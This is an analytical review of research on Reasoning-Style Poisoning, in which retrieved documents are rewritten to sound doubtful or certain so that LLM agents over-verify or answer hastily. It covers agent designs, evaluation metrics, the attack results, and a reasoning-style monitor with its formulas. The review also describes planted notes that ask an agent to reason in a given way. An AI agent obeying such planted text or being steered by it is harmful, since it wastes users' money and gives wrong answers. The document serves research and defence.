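# Attacks that change how an LLM agent reasons through the style of what it reads

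## How agents answer multi-hop questions and where outside text enters

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. The model writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it gives an answer. People use agents to look things up, compare products and check claims. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, some of whom have reasons to interfere.

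Security researchers have mostly studied attacks that plant false information or commands. An attacker can also leave the facts alone and change only how a document sounds. *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer* (Zhou and Wang, 2025) introduced the name Reasoning-Style Poisoning for this attack. Zhou and Wang rewrote retrieved documents to sound doubtful or certain. They expected doubtful documents to make the agent check endlessly and certain ones to make it stop too soon. A poisoned document is one that an adversary writes or alters so that an agent will retrieve it and behave differently. Judging a style attack requires some understanding of how an agent gets from question to answer and what the usual tests measure.

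### One question, step by step

Answering a multi-hop question requires combining facts from two or more documents. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a question asking when Radiohead's singer and songwriter was born. The reader must first identify the singer as Thom Yorke, whom the paper calls the "bridge entity", and then find his birthday.

ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, is the simplest of the standard agent designs. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to alternate thoughts with three kinds of action on Wikipedia. A search returns the first five sentences of the page with a given name, or five similar titles if no such page exists. A lookup returns the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase. "Finish" submits the answer. The table paraphrases one of six worked examples they wrote by hand for the model to imitate.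 The question asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into.

| Step | Thought (model's text) | Action (model's text) | Observation (outsiders' text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the orogeny, then the area its eastern sector reaches, then that area's elevation | Search for the Colorado orogeny | It was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
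| 2 | Nothing here on the eastern sector | Look up "eastern sector" on the page | The sector extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | The elevation of the High Plains is still missing | Search for the High Plains | The name covers two different regions |
| 4 | The one in the United States is the right one | Search for that page | The plains rise from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | That range answers the question | Finish with the range | None |

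The full record of thoughts, actions and observations is the agent's trace. In this trace, outside text written by Wikipedia's editors enters at four points, all in the last column. Even the observation at step 3 changed what came next, though it contained no part of the answer.

Each observation also stays in the model's context for the rest of the task. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, the agent chooses its action *a<sub>t</sub>* by a policy π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *c<sub>t</sub>*), where the context *c<sub>t</sub>* = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>t−1</sub>, *o<sub>t</sub>*) holds every observation and action so far. The model's thoughts are added to the context too. So the sentence about the High Plains that arrives at step 2 is still there when the model writes its thoughts at steps 3, 4 and 5. If the tone of that sentence made the thought at step 3 hesitant, that thought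 would also stay in the context. Whether models pick up tone this way is an empirical question, but Zhou and Wang take it as their working hypothesis and call it mimetic behaviour.

Agents that browse the open web have many more such openings. *LoginTrap* (2026), a paper on phishing-style attacks, lists page text, the underlying HTML, the simplified page descriptions meant for screen readers, the rendered image and the sequence of screens. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) uses copies of sites such as Amazon and LinkedIn because the public can edit so much of their content, such as reviews, comments, posts and profile bios. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assume an adversary who can alter anything a tool returns but cannot touch the model's weights, its internal state or its system prompt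 (the developer's standing instructions).

### Self-critique and branching

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds self-critique to the loop. An actor (often a ReAct agent) attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model call produces a short reflection on what went wrong. The reflection goes into a memory, usually of one to three entries, which the actor reads before trying again.

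One of their printed traces concerns an actor in the 1980 film *Grown-Ups* who was best known for a role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*. On the first try, the agent found the film's cast list, which included Sam Kelly, but then turned to Gorden Kaye, a star of the sitcom who was not on the list. The evaluator marked the answer wrong. On the second try, the agent searched for Sam Kelly and answered correctly. The reflection printed with the trace recommends searching for Gorden Kaye, which was the original mistake. Learning that the first answer was wrong probably helped the agent more than the advice did.

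An agent is not always told whether its answer was correct. Shinn and colleagues told theirs after every HotpotQA attempt, but the version that Zhou and Wang attacked has, by their description, only a prompt to review progress and look for errors. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-critique without a grader in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. GPT-4, working from memory, scored 49% on HotpotQA at first, 49% after one round of critique and 43% after two, while the number of model calls rose from one to three to five. The sample of 100 questions is too small to carry much weight, but the score on school mathematics problems also fell, from 95.5% to 89.0%. These are old models, but *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) still describes unaided self-correction as contested, and reports that on objective tasks a revision behaves much like a fresh attempt. Developers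 continue to use the design. For example, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) combines Reflexion with ReAct.

A self-critique step therefore uses tokens whether or not anything needs fixing, and it gives a doubtful tone another chance to affect the agent's reasoning. The critic looks for faults in a trace that contains the outsider's sentences, and a passage that sounds unsure gives it something to criticize. In the full design, the resulting reflection is then in memory when the next attempt starts.

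A critic might also help the agent by noticing that it is going in circles. Zhan and colleagues planted fake academic papers that cited one another in a loop. Among runs in which Llama-3 actually used its tools, 87.5% entered the loop under plain ReAct and 68.6% under Reflexion. The ReAct figure comes from only eight runs, so this is weak evidence that a critic helps.

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) have the model propose several candidate thoughts at each step and then evaluate them, either one at a time with labels such as "sure", "maybe" and "impossible", or by a vote. A search procedure keeps the most promising candidates and discards the rest. They tested this on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with a single chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer) and 74%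 when the procedure kept five candidates per step. The other tasks were creative writing and small crosswords, so none of the tasks required searching for documents. Zhou and Wang adapted the method to question answering, with three candidates per step and a maximum depth of five.

In a branching search, a passage that expresses doubt could affect both the candidates the model writes and the scores it gives them. A score of "maybe" keeps a branch open where "sure" might have ended the search. But if the doubt lowers every candidate's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, and a procedure that always keeps the top few would proceed as before. The extra exposure from branching therefore depends on the stopping rule as well as the number of candidates.

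### Facts, instructions and manner

Suppose a local-history page says that a footbridge opened in 1931. An adversary could change the date to 1913, or add an instruction, such as a line telling any AI assistant to reply in rhyme. The adversary could also change only the style, writing that the bridge "appears to have opened in 1931" or "undoubtedly opened in 1931". "Appears" is a hedge, a word or phrase that lowers expressed certainty, and "undoubtedly" is a certainty marker, which raises it.

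The distinction between facts and instructions is fairly well established. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates it with two notices from a website selling airline tickets for £100. One is an instruction to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other is a promise to refund 90% of the price after three days, which contains no instruction and is harmful only if it is a lie. To guard against such lies, Schlichtkrull proposes that the agent fact-check claims by looking for outside evidence and weighing the source. He concedes that the extra rounds of retrieval take time and money.

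That remedy works less well against a page where only the style has changed. There is no false date to find, and a doubtful tone would push the agent to do the same checking that Schlichtkrull recommends.

In practice the categories overlap. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) tests whether wording affects an agent's choice between two skills, or add-on packages it can load, that do the same thing. The experiment added one sentence to the description of one skill. Some of these sentences exaggerated what the skill could do, which is a false claim of fact, and others used directive language, which comes close to an instruction. A preference for the reworded skill would therefore not show that style alone caused it.

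Zhan and colleagues came closer to that with matched pairs of almost equal length, each stating the same claim once with a hedge and once confidently. Agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims in the hedged wording and 6.8% in the confident one. These percentages imply about ten rejections against five, out of roughly seventy judgements of each wording, and two of the five models account for the whole gap. This is a reason to take manner seriously, but a weak one. "Results suggest" and "results prove" also arguably make different claims about the evidence, so the pairs may differ in content as well as manner.

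### What the tests count

A change of manner might cause two opposite failures. Over-verification is further checking or searching that uses tokens without improving the answer, such as searching for the elevation of the High Plains again after step 4 of the Colorado example had supplied it. Haste is answering before making the checks that the question needs, such as stopping at step 2 and filling in an elevation from memory. Over-verification mainly increases token use, while haste mainly reduces accuracy. However, an agent that reaches its step limit while still checking may return no answer, and a hasty agent may guess right often enough to matter. In the original ReAct experiments, the model scored 27.4% on HotpotQA when it searched and 29.4% when it reasoned from memory.

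Yang and colleagues' HotpotQA dataset contains 112,779 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. In a hand-checked sample of 100, 42% required finding a bridge entity first, 27% compared two things, and about 6% needed only one paragraph. In the "distractor" setting, the system receives the two necessary paragraphs mixed with eight others. Researchers still use the dataset, and *KGCaRe* (2026) reports tests on 500 of its questions. The usual score is exact match, the share of answers that match the reference wording. F1, another score, gives partial credit for overlapping words.

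*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) tests how well systems check single claims. It contains 185,445 short claims, which annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences and often altered. Each claim is labelled supported, refuted, or not enough information. Only 12.15% of the claims need evidence from more than one page. Label accuracy is the share of claims a system labels correctly. The test set is balanced, so random guessing would score about 33%.

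FEVER's third label, "not enough information," makes it sensitive to doubt in a way that HotpotQA is not. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to choose this label for the claim that Shakira is Canadian, even if they had a sentence calling her Colombian, because a person can hold two citizenships. An agent that comes to doubt a good source could wrongly choose the same label.

The two basic measures of an agent's computation are the number of steps (passes through the loop) and the number of tokens the model processes. The token count can grow much faster than the step count because the model processes its whole context at each step. If the prompt has *p* tokens and every step adds *m* more, the model processes *Tp* + *mT*(*T* − 1)/2 tokens over *T* steps. With *p* = 1,000 and *m* = 200, that is 7,000 tokens for five steps and 19,000 for ten. A study that counted only newly written text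 would report a much smaller increase for the same behaviour.

Agent designs also differ in how many tokens they use without an attack. On clean documents, Zhou and Wang's gpt-4.1 agents used about 2,100 tokens with ReAct, 4,500 with Reflexion and 15,200 with Tree of Thoughts. A fair comparison therefore uses the token multiple, which is the number of tokens used under attack divided by the number used on the same task without it. Tokens per correct answer, the total tokens used divided by the number of questions answered correctly, also accounts for accuracy.

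Accuracy can miss a change in an agent's process because it measures only the final answer. The 2018 baseline system for HotpotQA matched the reference answer on 45.46% of questions in the distractor setting, but on only 12.04% did it also pick out exactly the right supporting sentences. FEVER's baseline dropped from 50.91% to 31.87% when the evidence also had to be right. Yao and colleagues read a sample of ReAct traces by hand and found that 6% of the answers marked right relied on invented reasoning or facts. They also found that 29% of the failures were correct answers that did not match the reference wording. An agent that picked up hedged wording from a source and answered "probably 1931" would fail exact match just because of the added word, even if it searched the same way as before.

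Over-verification is the easiest change to overlook because accuracy can barely change. With a doubtful document among its inputs, Zhou and Wang's ReAct agent scored 0.83 in exact match, down from 0.84, but used roughly twice as many tokens.

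## Retrieved documents rewritten to sound doubtful or certain

Zhou and Wang assume an adversary who can act only by getting a page into the set of documents that an agent retrieves. The adversary keeps the page's facts, gives no commands, and relies on tone to spoil the agent's work. Getting the page retrieved is an obstacle outside the laboratory, where Zhou and Wang concede it would require manipulating search rankings or gaining access to the database the agent reads from. Their experiments start with the poisoned document already in place.

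A page that sounds doubtful is meant to cause what Zhou and Wang call "analysis paralysis", an extreme form of over-verification, while one that sounds certain is meant to cause "cognitive haste". They think the danger is greatest in fields such as finance and law, and with agents that can spend money without asking anyone.

### The rewriting and a blunter alternative

A doubtful-sounding page wastes tokens only if it makes the agent's own thoughts doubtful and those thoughts lead the agent to search again when it would otherwise have answered. Zhou and Wang attribute the change in the agent's thoughts to imitation.

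An agent that reads that the records on a bridge are fragmentary might search further, as a careful person would, because it has learned that the evidence is incomplete. It might also be imitating the text's doubtful tone. Token totals and the number of correct answers cannot show which explanation is right, because both would lead to more searching.

In Zhou and Wang's method, Generative Style Injection, a language model rewrites the page in the chosen tone but must keep the facts the same. In the footbridge example, the date of 1931 would appear in both versions, but the doubtful version would emphasize how fragmentary the documentation is, while the certain version would present the date as universally understood. To prevent misuse, Zhou and Wang have not released the weights of the rewriting model.

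In a comparison condition called Meta-RSP, the document includes a note asking the assistant to reason in a particular way. The paralysis version asks for extreme caution and repeated searching, and a matching version asks for haste. The comparison gives some idea of how far the same model will move when a document openly tells it to. If tone alone moved the model as far, that would be a serious problem.

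For each question, Zhou and Wang supplied five documents and altered one. This setup is closer to HotpotQA's distractor setting than to web search, which probably matters for over-verification. An agent that searches the same five documents again will find nothing new, so almost any extra searching is wasted. On the open web, another search might find a clearer page that settles the doubt, or more poisoned pages if the adversary had planted them.

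They measured exact match or label accuracy, the number of tokens and steps, and three scores for the style of the agent's reasoning. The three scores make up their Reasoning Style Vector.

### Doubtful documents

Zhou and Wang tested gpt-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on HotpotQA with documents rewritten to sound doubtful. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the other two are calculated from those by division.

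| Agent design | Documents | Exact match | Tokens | Token multiple | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Clean | 0.84 | 2.1k | 1.0 | 2.5k |
| ReAct | One with instructions | 0.84 | 3.9k | 1.9 | 4.6k |
| ReAct | One in a doubtful tone | 0.83 | 4.3k | 2.0 | 5.2k |
| Reflexion | Clean | 0.87 | 4.5k | 1.0 | 5.2k |
| Reflexion | One with instructions | 0.86 | 8.2k | 1.8 | 9.5k |
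| Reflexion | One in a doubtful tone | 0.85 | 13.1k | 2.9 | 15.4k |
| Tree of Thoughts | Clean | 0.89 | 15.2k | 1.0 | 17.1k |
| Tree of Thoughts | One with instructions | 0.89 | 28.5k | 1.9 | 32.0k |
| Tree of Thoughts | One in a doubtful tone | 0.88 | 32.4k | 2.1 | 36.8k |

The doubtful document lowered the agents' exact match by one or two percentage points and at least doubled their token use. This effect is almost entirely over-verification, since the agents did far more work and arrived at nearly the same answers.

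The last column shows that a ReAct agent with a doubtful document used about as many tokens per correct answer as a Reflexion agent with clean ones. A Reflexion agent with a doubtful document still used fewer than a Tree of Thoughts agent with clean ones. So in this experiment the developer's choice of design affected token use more than the attack did. Exact match on clean documents also rose from 0.84 with ReAct to 0.89 with Tree of Thoughts, while the tokens added by the attack brought no improvement.

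Zhou and Wang say that both of the more elaborate designs amplify paralysis, but the evidence for Tree of Thoughts is thin. Its token multiple of 2.1 is barely above ReAct's 2.0, and the gap could be noise. It did add the most tokens, about 17,000 per question, but mainly because it uses so many to begin with. The maximum depth of five may also have limited the multiple, since a search that normally goes two or three levels deep has little room to grow.

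Reflexion's multiple of 2.9 does stand out. Zhou and Wang explain it by saying that the self-critique step treats hesitation in the trace as a sign that the last answer was inadequate, and sends the agent back to check. That is plausible, but the results with explicit instructions make it less convincing. A note that asks for doubt and repeated searching should also fill the trace with hesitation for the critic to amplify, yet with that note Reflexion's multiple was 1.8, slightly below the figures for the other two designs. The critic may discount hesitation when it can see the request for it. The 13.1k figure could also be a fluke, and the whole case for amplification by self-critique depends on it.

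There is little other work to compare it with. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) classified attacks by the stage of the agent's loop they target. In the 274 papers they collected, most attacks targeted reasoning or the choice of action, and the fewest targeted reflection.

### Loops and the 4.4-fold figure

With the rewritten documents, Reflexion matched the reference answer 85% of the time, against 87% with clean documents. Exact match counts a missing answer as a failure, so even when the agent spent longer on a question, it must nearly always have stopped with the right answer. Zhou and Wang nevertheless describe the effect as "infinite loops of re-verification" and write of an agent that never reaches a conclusion. A cap of ten steps would have ended any such loop.

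They illustrate the loop with a single trace, which they present as a representative failure on HotpotQA. The agent behaves normally for two steps, reads the poisoned document, and then keeps searching for the same information. Such runs may well occur, but the attack added only one or two failures per hundred questions, so we can learn little from a failed run about the typical attacked run, which took longer and then succeeded.

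Averages also don't show how the extra tokens were spread across runs. Zhou and Wang report an average of about 4,300 tokens for ReAct. Four runs in five could have used the normal 2,100 tokens and the fifth 13,000, or every run could have taken an extra step or two. A developer would respond differently to each case, because a tight step limit would cut off the long runs but wouldn't prevent a small increase in every run. The spread of token counts, or even just the median, would distinguish the two cases.

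In *OTora* (2026), a framework for testing attacks that inflate an agent's reasoning and tool use, an attack succeeds only if the agent still does its task correctly. An early failure counts as a win for the defence, because an agent that has failed stops using resources. This definition suits these results better than the language of infinite loops. By this standard, the attack in Zhou and Wang's experiment works partly because it reduces accuracy only slightly.

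Zhou and Wang say in their abstract that the attack increases reasoning steps by up to 4.4 times. Their tables don't include this figure, and the largest token increase they show is 2.9 times. Steps and tokens are different measures, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other, but it is hard to see how 4.4 could be an average for the runs in the table. If the token count includes rereading the whole context at each step, the earlier formula implies that 4.4 times as many steps would use more than 4.4 times as many tokens. If it includes only newly written text, tokens should rise by about 4.4 times. For them to rise by only 2.9 times, each step would have to be a third shorter under attack.

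The agent is capped at ten steps, so it can take 4.4 times as many steps only if it normally finishes in about two. That is possible when the documents are already supplied. The most likely explanation is that 4.4 was the most extreme case for one question or configuration, which is legitimate to report but is weak evidence of the usual effect.

Some of the increase in tokens may have come from the length of the documents. Hedged prose tends to be longer than plain prose, and the model rereads it at every step. If rewriting added 150 tokens to a document and the agent took three steps, that alone would account for 450 tokens, or a fifth of the increase for ReAct. A condition in which the same model rewrites the document at the same length in a neutral tone would test this. Zhou and Wang's table of results compares stylized documents only with untouched ones and with ones that carry instructions.

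### Certain documents

To study haste, Zhou and Wang used a different model and dataset. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, documents written to sound certain and asked it to judge claims from the FEVER dataset.

| Agent design | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, instructions | Accuracy, certain tone | Loss from tone, in percentage points | Loss from tone, relative | Tokens, clean to certain tone |
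|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 17 | 24% | 1.8k to 1.6k |
| Reflexion | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 17 | 23% | 3.2k to 2.9k |
| Tree of Thoughts | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 16 | 21% | 11.5k to 10.8k |

Zhou and Wang report relative losses of 23%, 22% and 20%, apparently cutting off the decimals, and say accuracy dropped by about 22%. Accuracy fell by 16 or 17 percentage points, but a reader could easily take their figure to mean 22 points. The drop is still large, as the ReAct agent lost over two fifths of its advantage over random guessing.

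The three designs lost almost the same amount, so self-critique and branching neither increased haste nor protected against it. This may be surprising for Reflexion, because its critic is meant to catch unchecked answers.

It is less clear that Zhou and Wang measured haste. Token use fell by only 6% to 11%. ReAct used 200 fewer tokens per claim, which is probably less than one step uses if the count includes rereading the documents. Perhaps the agents skipped a step in a quarter or a third of the runs, or perhaps they kept every step and wrote slightly shorter thoughts. Tokens per correct answer rose by 16% to 18%, because so many of the answers were now wrong.

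It is also unclear why true documents cause so many errors. Most FEVER claims need evidence from only one page. If the altered document held the evidence for a claim, an agent that trusted it at once should usually have been right. If it did not, the agent must have stopped before reaching the relevant page or treated an irrelevant page as settling the question.

Another possibility is that the agents checked as much as before but were too easily persuaded. If a page nearly establishes a claim, a very certain tone may lead the agent to answer "supported" when the right label is "not enough information". Zhou and Wang's explanation supports this reading, since they write that Qwen3-32B readily accepts the framing of a fact as universally understood. That would be credulity, which a model can show however much it checks. Breaking down the errors by label and counting the steps before each wrong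 answer would help distinguish credulity from haste.

The result concerns single claims and may not carry over to multi-hop questions. An agent that stops after one confident page on a multi-hop question lacks a fact it needs, so stopping early could do more damage. But the missing fact is also easier to notice. If an agent is asked for the birthday of Radiohead's singer and has found only the singer's name, it can tell that it hasn't finished, even if the page sounded confident.

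A more recent experiment bears on one part of the haste hypothesis, that models are easier to mislead when they answer without thinking. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models on records containing planted falsehoods. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answered directly, in a condition labelled "Cautious", it got 37 of 96 poisoned inputs right. With reasoning set to low, it got 92 right, using an average of only about 30 reasoning tokens. Its mean response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds.

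So a very small amount of deliberation can make a big difference, and an adversary who could remove it would gain a lot. But in this experiment the researchers removed the reasoning with a setting. It is still unknown whether a document's tone can make a model skip reasoning it would otherwise have done. The records in *Too Fast to Doubt?* also contained false content, while Zhou and Wang's documents were meant to be true.

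Caution was an unreliable defense in that experiment. For models that answered without reasoning, the "Cautious" condition reduced the success of attacks that planted a conclusion, but for some of them it increased the success of attacks that planted evidence. This complicates the view that more doubt brings both more protection from error and higher running costs.

### Whether stronger models are more vulnerable

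Zhou and Wang argue that stronger reasoning models are more vulnerable to paralysis because they are better at following instructions and imitating what they read. They call this the Competence-Mimicry Paradox.

Zhou and Wang's results do not test this. A test would give a stronger and a weaker model the same doubtful documents on the same questions. Zhou and Wang report results for documents rewritten to sound doubtful only with gpt-4.1 on HotpotQA, and for documents rewritten to sound certain only with Qwen3-32B on FEVER. The model, the attack and the dataset all change together, so any of them could account for the difference in outcome. The table covers only six of the 24 possible combinations of two models, two attacks, two datasets and three agent designs. Given doubtful documents, Qwen3-32B might have wasted even more tokens than gpt-4.1 did.

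The paper also reports attack results for fewer models than its conclusion suggests. Zhou and Wang name Gemini 2.5 among the models in their experiments, but it has no row in the table of attack results, though it appears elsewhere in the paper as a judge of other agents' traces. And gpt-4.1 is an odd basis for a claim about stronger reasoning models, because it is not a reasoning model in the usual sense. It does not produce a long chain of thought before answering unless prompted to.

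There is evidence, however, that explicit reasoning helps agents resist attacks with false content. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) tested agents that research a question across many web pages, some of which contained planted evidence. It compared the same models with explicit reasoning on and off, which isolates the effect of reasoning much better than comparing different models on different tasks. In both models tested this way, reasoning improved every measure of robustness. In one case, with a defence in place, the failure measure fell from 30.1 to 21.3.

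This doesn't refute the Competence-Mimicry Paradox, because a model that reasons at length may be better at spotting a lie and also have more reasoning to waste when a document sounds unsure. But it does mean that any claim that more capable models are more vulnerable has to specify the attack.

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* also reports that, by a strict standard, agents' rate of independent verification was about 2% without the defence and about 17% with it. The added verification did not eliminate failures. An agent that checks so little might benefit from a page that sounds doubtful when other pages contain lies. Zhou and Wang's set-up could not show this, because every document in it was supposed to be accurate and extra checking had no errors to catch.

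A smaller conflict is that Zhou and Wang describe the style attack in their text as slightly weaker than outright instructions, while their table shows it as stronger in all six comparisons. The doubtful tone increased token use more than the request for caution did, and the certain tone reduced accuracy more than the request for speed did.

If the table is right, this is one of the more interesting findings in the paper. Developers have worked hard to make models ignore commands in documents, so a model might resist the request and still pick up the tone. If the text is right, or was written about earlier results, the comparison could go either way. Most of the gaps are small anyway, such as 0.62 versus 0.65 for Tree of Thoughts on FEVER.

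### Sample sizes, references and replications

The reliability of such gaps depends on the number of questions, which Zhou and Wang do not report. They also give no confidence intervals. Treating each condition as an independent sample allows a rough estimate of how reliable the gaps would be at different sample sizes.

With 100 questions per condition, the 95% interval around an exact match of 0.84 would be about seven percentage points either way, so a change from 0.84 to 0.83 could easily be chance. The fall on FEVER from 0.72 to 0.55 would probably be real, though it could be anywhere from 4 to 30 points. The difference between 0.61 with instructions and 0.55 with a tone of certainty could also easily be chance. Detecting a six-point gap would take about 500 questions per condition. Running every condition on the same questions and comparing the results question by question would help,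 because every condition would then include the same hard questions.

The exact-match score of 0.84 on clean documents is very high for a metric that can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording, and it is about three times the original ReAct agent's score. Better models and ready-supplied documents explain much of the improvement, but a selected set of questions or a lenient scoring rule could also have contributed. There is no way to know without the details.

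An appendix says it will include the agents' prompts, the settings and the details of the rewriting method "once the experiments are finalized". Taken literally, this means the numbers in the tables are provisional, though the phrase may just be left over from a draft. Either way, another group repeating the experiment would have to guess at the prompts, and a prompt that tells an agent when to stop could easily affect how much it over-verifies.

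The input filters that Zhou and Wang tested did not flag the rewritten documents. This is roughly what one would expect given the purpose of such filters, though Zhou and Wang present it as a failure of leading defences. One of the filters, PIGuard, is a classifier that looks for instructions hidden in text, so it treats a document without any as harmless. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed it partly to avoid false alarms. In *PIGuard*, they report that the accuracy of existing filters dropped to around 60% on 339 harmless texts they had assembled, which contained words common in attacks.

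*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for instructions planted in an agent's surroundings, includes a defence in which a model rewrites each observation as "neutral, factual information only" to remove commanding language. This rewriting might also neutralise a doubtful or certain tone, but *INFUSE* compared defences using 20 attacks that planted instructions, so its results do not show whether it would.

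Zhou and Wang's references to the defence literature contain errors. They attribute PIGuard to Kevin Wu and three co-authors and give it a subtitle about instruction injection, but the proceedings list Hao Li, Xiaogeng Liu, Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, and a different subtitle. For their paraphrasing defence, Zhou and Wang cite a paper on "the failure of semantic isolation" in the 2025 Findings volume of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. No paper with that title seems to exist. The volume does include *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which is on the same subject but has a different title and different authors from the paper they cite.

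Zhou and Wang's other source for paraphrasing, a paper credited jointly to Google DeepMind and an "Anthropic Safety Team", is equally hard to trace. Google DeepMind (2025) did publish an account of its own defences against planted instructions, which recommends several layers of protection, including training the model to resist such instructions and checking its inputs and outputs. Zhou and Wang may have meant this account, or it may be unrelated.

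Because of the bad references, readers can't look up how the paraphrasing defence is supposed to work, which removes one of the few ways of checking what was done. The references also suggest that nobody went over the paper carefully before its release. The measurements may still be right, but readers have to take the tables on trust more than usual.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a later version with the missing details. Shahriar and colleagues cite the paper in the current version of their survey, and *OEP* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that learn from their own past experience, lists it as a 2025 preprint. These citations show that other researchers know of the idea, but they don't add evidence for it.

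No one seems to have tested the attack on models released in 2026, either. Both gpt-4.1 and Qwen3-32B date from spring 2025. Many newer models reason at length before they act, so a doubtful tone could affect more of their reasoning, but they may also be better at judging when they have enough evidence to stop.

Finding out would take little compute. Running all three designs on 500 HotpotQA questions, once with clean documents and once with one document rewritten to sound doubtful, would use about 36 million tokens at the token counts Zhou and Wang report.

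## Measuring and monitoring how an agent reasons

Token counts can show that a document written in a doubtful tone made an agent do more work, but not whether the agent repeated a search, followed up irrelevant names or just wrote longer thoughts. Zhou and Wang designed the three scores in their Reasoning Style Vector to distinguish these cases. They calculate the scores at each step from the agent's thoughts and actions, and their monitor, RSP-M, uses the scores to raise an alarm while the agent is still running.

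### Repetition, confidence and focus

The verification score, *V*, measures how closely a new search resembles the earlier ones. An embedding model turns each query into a vector (a list of numbers) so that queries with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If **q**<sub>t</sub> is the vector for the query at step *t*, and **m**<sub>t</sub> is the average of the vectors for all earlier queries, then

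*V<sub>t</sub>* = ½ [cos(**q**<sub>t</sub>, **m**<sub>t</sub>) + 1]

Zhou and Wang interpret a value near 1 as paralysis, because the agent keeps asking for the same thing, and a value near 0 as haste, because the agent has moved to a new topic without checking what it found on the last one.

The self-confidence score, *S*, comes from two word lists. If the thought at step *t* contains *c* certainty markers, such as "definitely" or "proven", and *h* hedges, such as "maybe" or "unclear", then

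*S<sub>t</sub>* = *c* / (*c* + *h* + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A low score is meant to indicate self-doubt and a high one overconfidence.

The attention score, *A*, measures how closely related the named entities (people, places, works and so on) in the agent's thoughts are. If the thoughts up to step *t* name *k* entities with vectors **e**<sub>1</sub> to **e**<sub>k</sub>, then

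*A<sub>t</sub>* = 1 − [2 / (*k*(*k* − 1))] Σ<sub>i<j</sub> [1 − cos(**e**<sub>i</sub>, **e**<sub>j</sub>)]

There are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of entities, so *A* is the average cosine over all pairs. Zhou and Wang associate a low *A* with scattered attention in a paralysed agent and a high *A* with tunnel vision in a hasty one.

All three scores exclude the text that the agent retrieves. Otherwise a page with a doubtful tone would lower *S* as soon as the agent opened it, even if the agent ignored the tone. The separation is incomplete, though, because an agent that summarizes the page as "the records are unclear" adds a hedge to its own thoughts. *S* then falls whether the agent has become doubtful or is only reporting what it read.

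### A short trace worked by hand

Suppose an agent is asked when the designer of the Mill Lane footbridge was born, and it reads a page that names the designer, Ada Crane, in a doubtful tone. In this invented trace, each query's vector has two numbers, while a real embedding model's would have hundreds or thousands.

| Step | Thought | Search | Query vector | *V* | *S* | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
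| 1 | I need the designer of the Mill Lane footbridge | Footbridge designer | (1, 0) | None | 0 | None |
| 2 | Maybe it was Ada Crane, but the records are unclear | Footbridge designer records | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | It was definitely Crane, but her birth year is unclear | Ada Crane birth year | (0, 1) | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Crane was born in 1898 | None; the agent answers | None | None | 0 | 0.40 |

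At step 1, there is no earlier search to compare with, so *V* has no value. At step 2, the cosine between (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0) is 0.8, so *V* is ½(0.8 + 1) = 0.90. At step 3, the average of the earlier vectors is (0.9, 0.3). Its cosine with (0, 1) is about 0.32, so *V* is about 0.66.

The thought at step 2 has two hedges and no certainty markers, so *S* is 0. Step 3 has one of each, so *S* is 0.50 if we ignore ε. The only two entities in the thoughts are the footbridge and Crane, so if the cosine between them is 0.40, *A* is 0.40.

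*V* works here, because the wasted search at step 2 gets the highest score. *S* does not work, because the plain, correct statement at step 4 scores 0, the same as the doubtful thought at step 2.

### Limits of the formulas

The zero at step 4 will be common, because people and models often state things without using a word from either list. Any thought without a certainty marker scores zero, whether it has no hedges or ten. Adding 1 to each count, so that *S* = (*c* + 1)/(*c* + *h* + 2), would give a thought with no words from either list 0.5 and let the score fall with each added hedge. Both versions would mishandle negation, since "this is not proven" contains a certainty marker.

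*S* cannot be negative, because *c* and *h* are counts, but Zhou and Wang report that it "drops below 0.0" in the failed run they plot. They may have rescaled the scores for the plot, for instance by subtracting an average, or used a different formula. They also write that the low score prevents the agent from finishing, but *S* only describes the agent's text, and an agent can finish with a score of 0, as at step 4.

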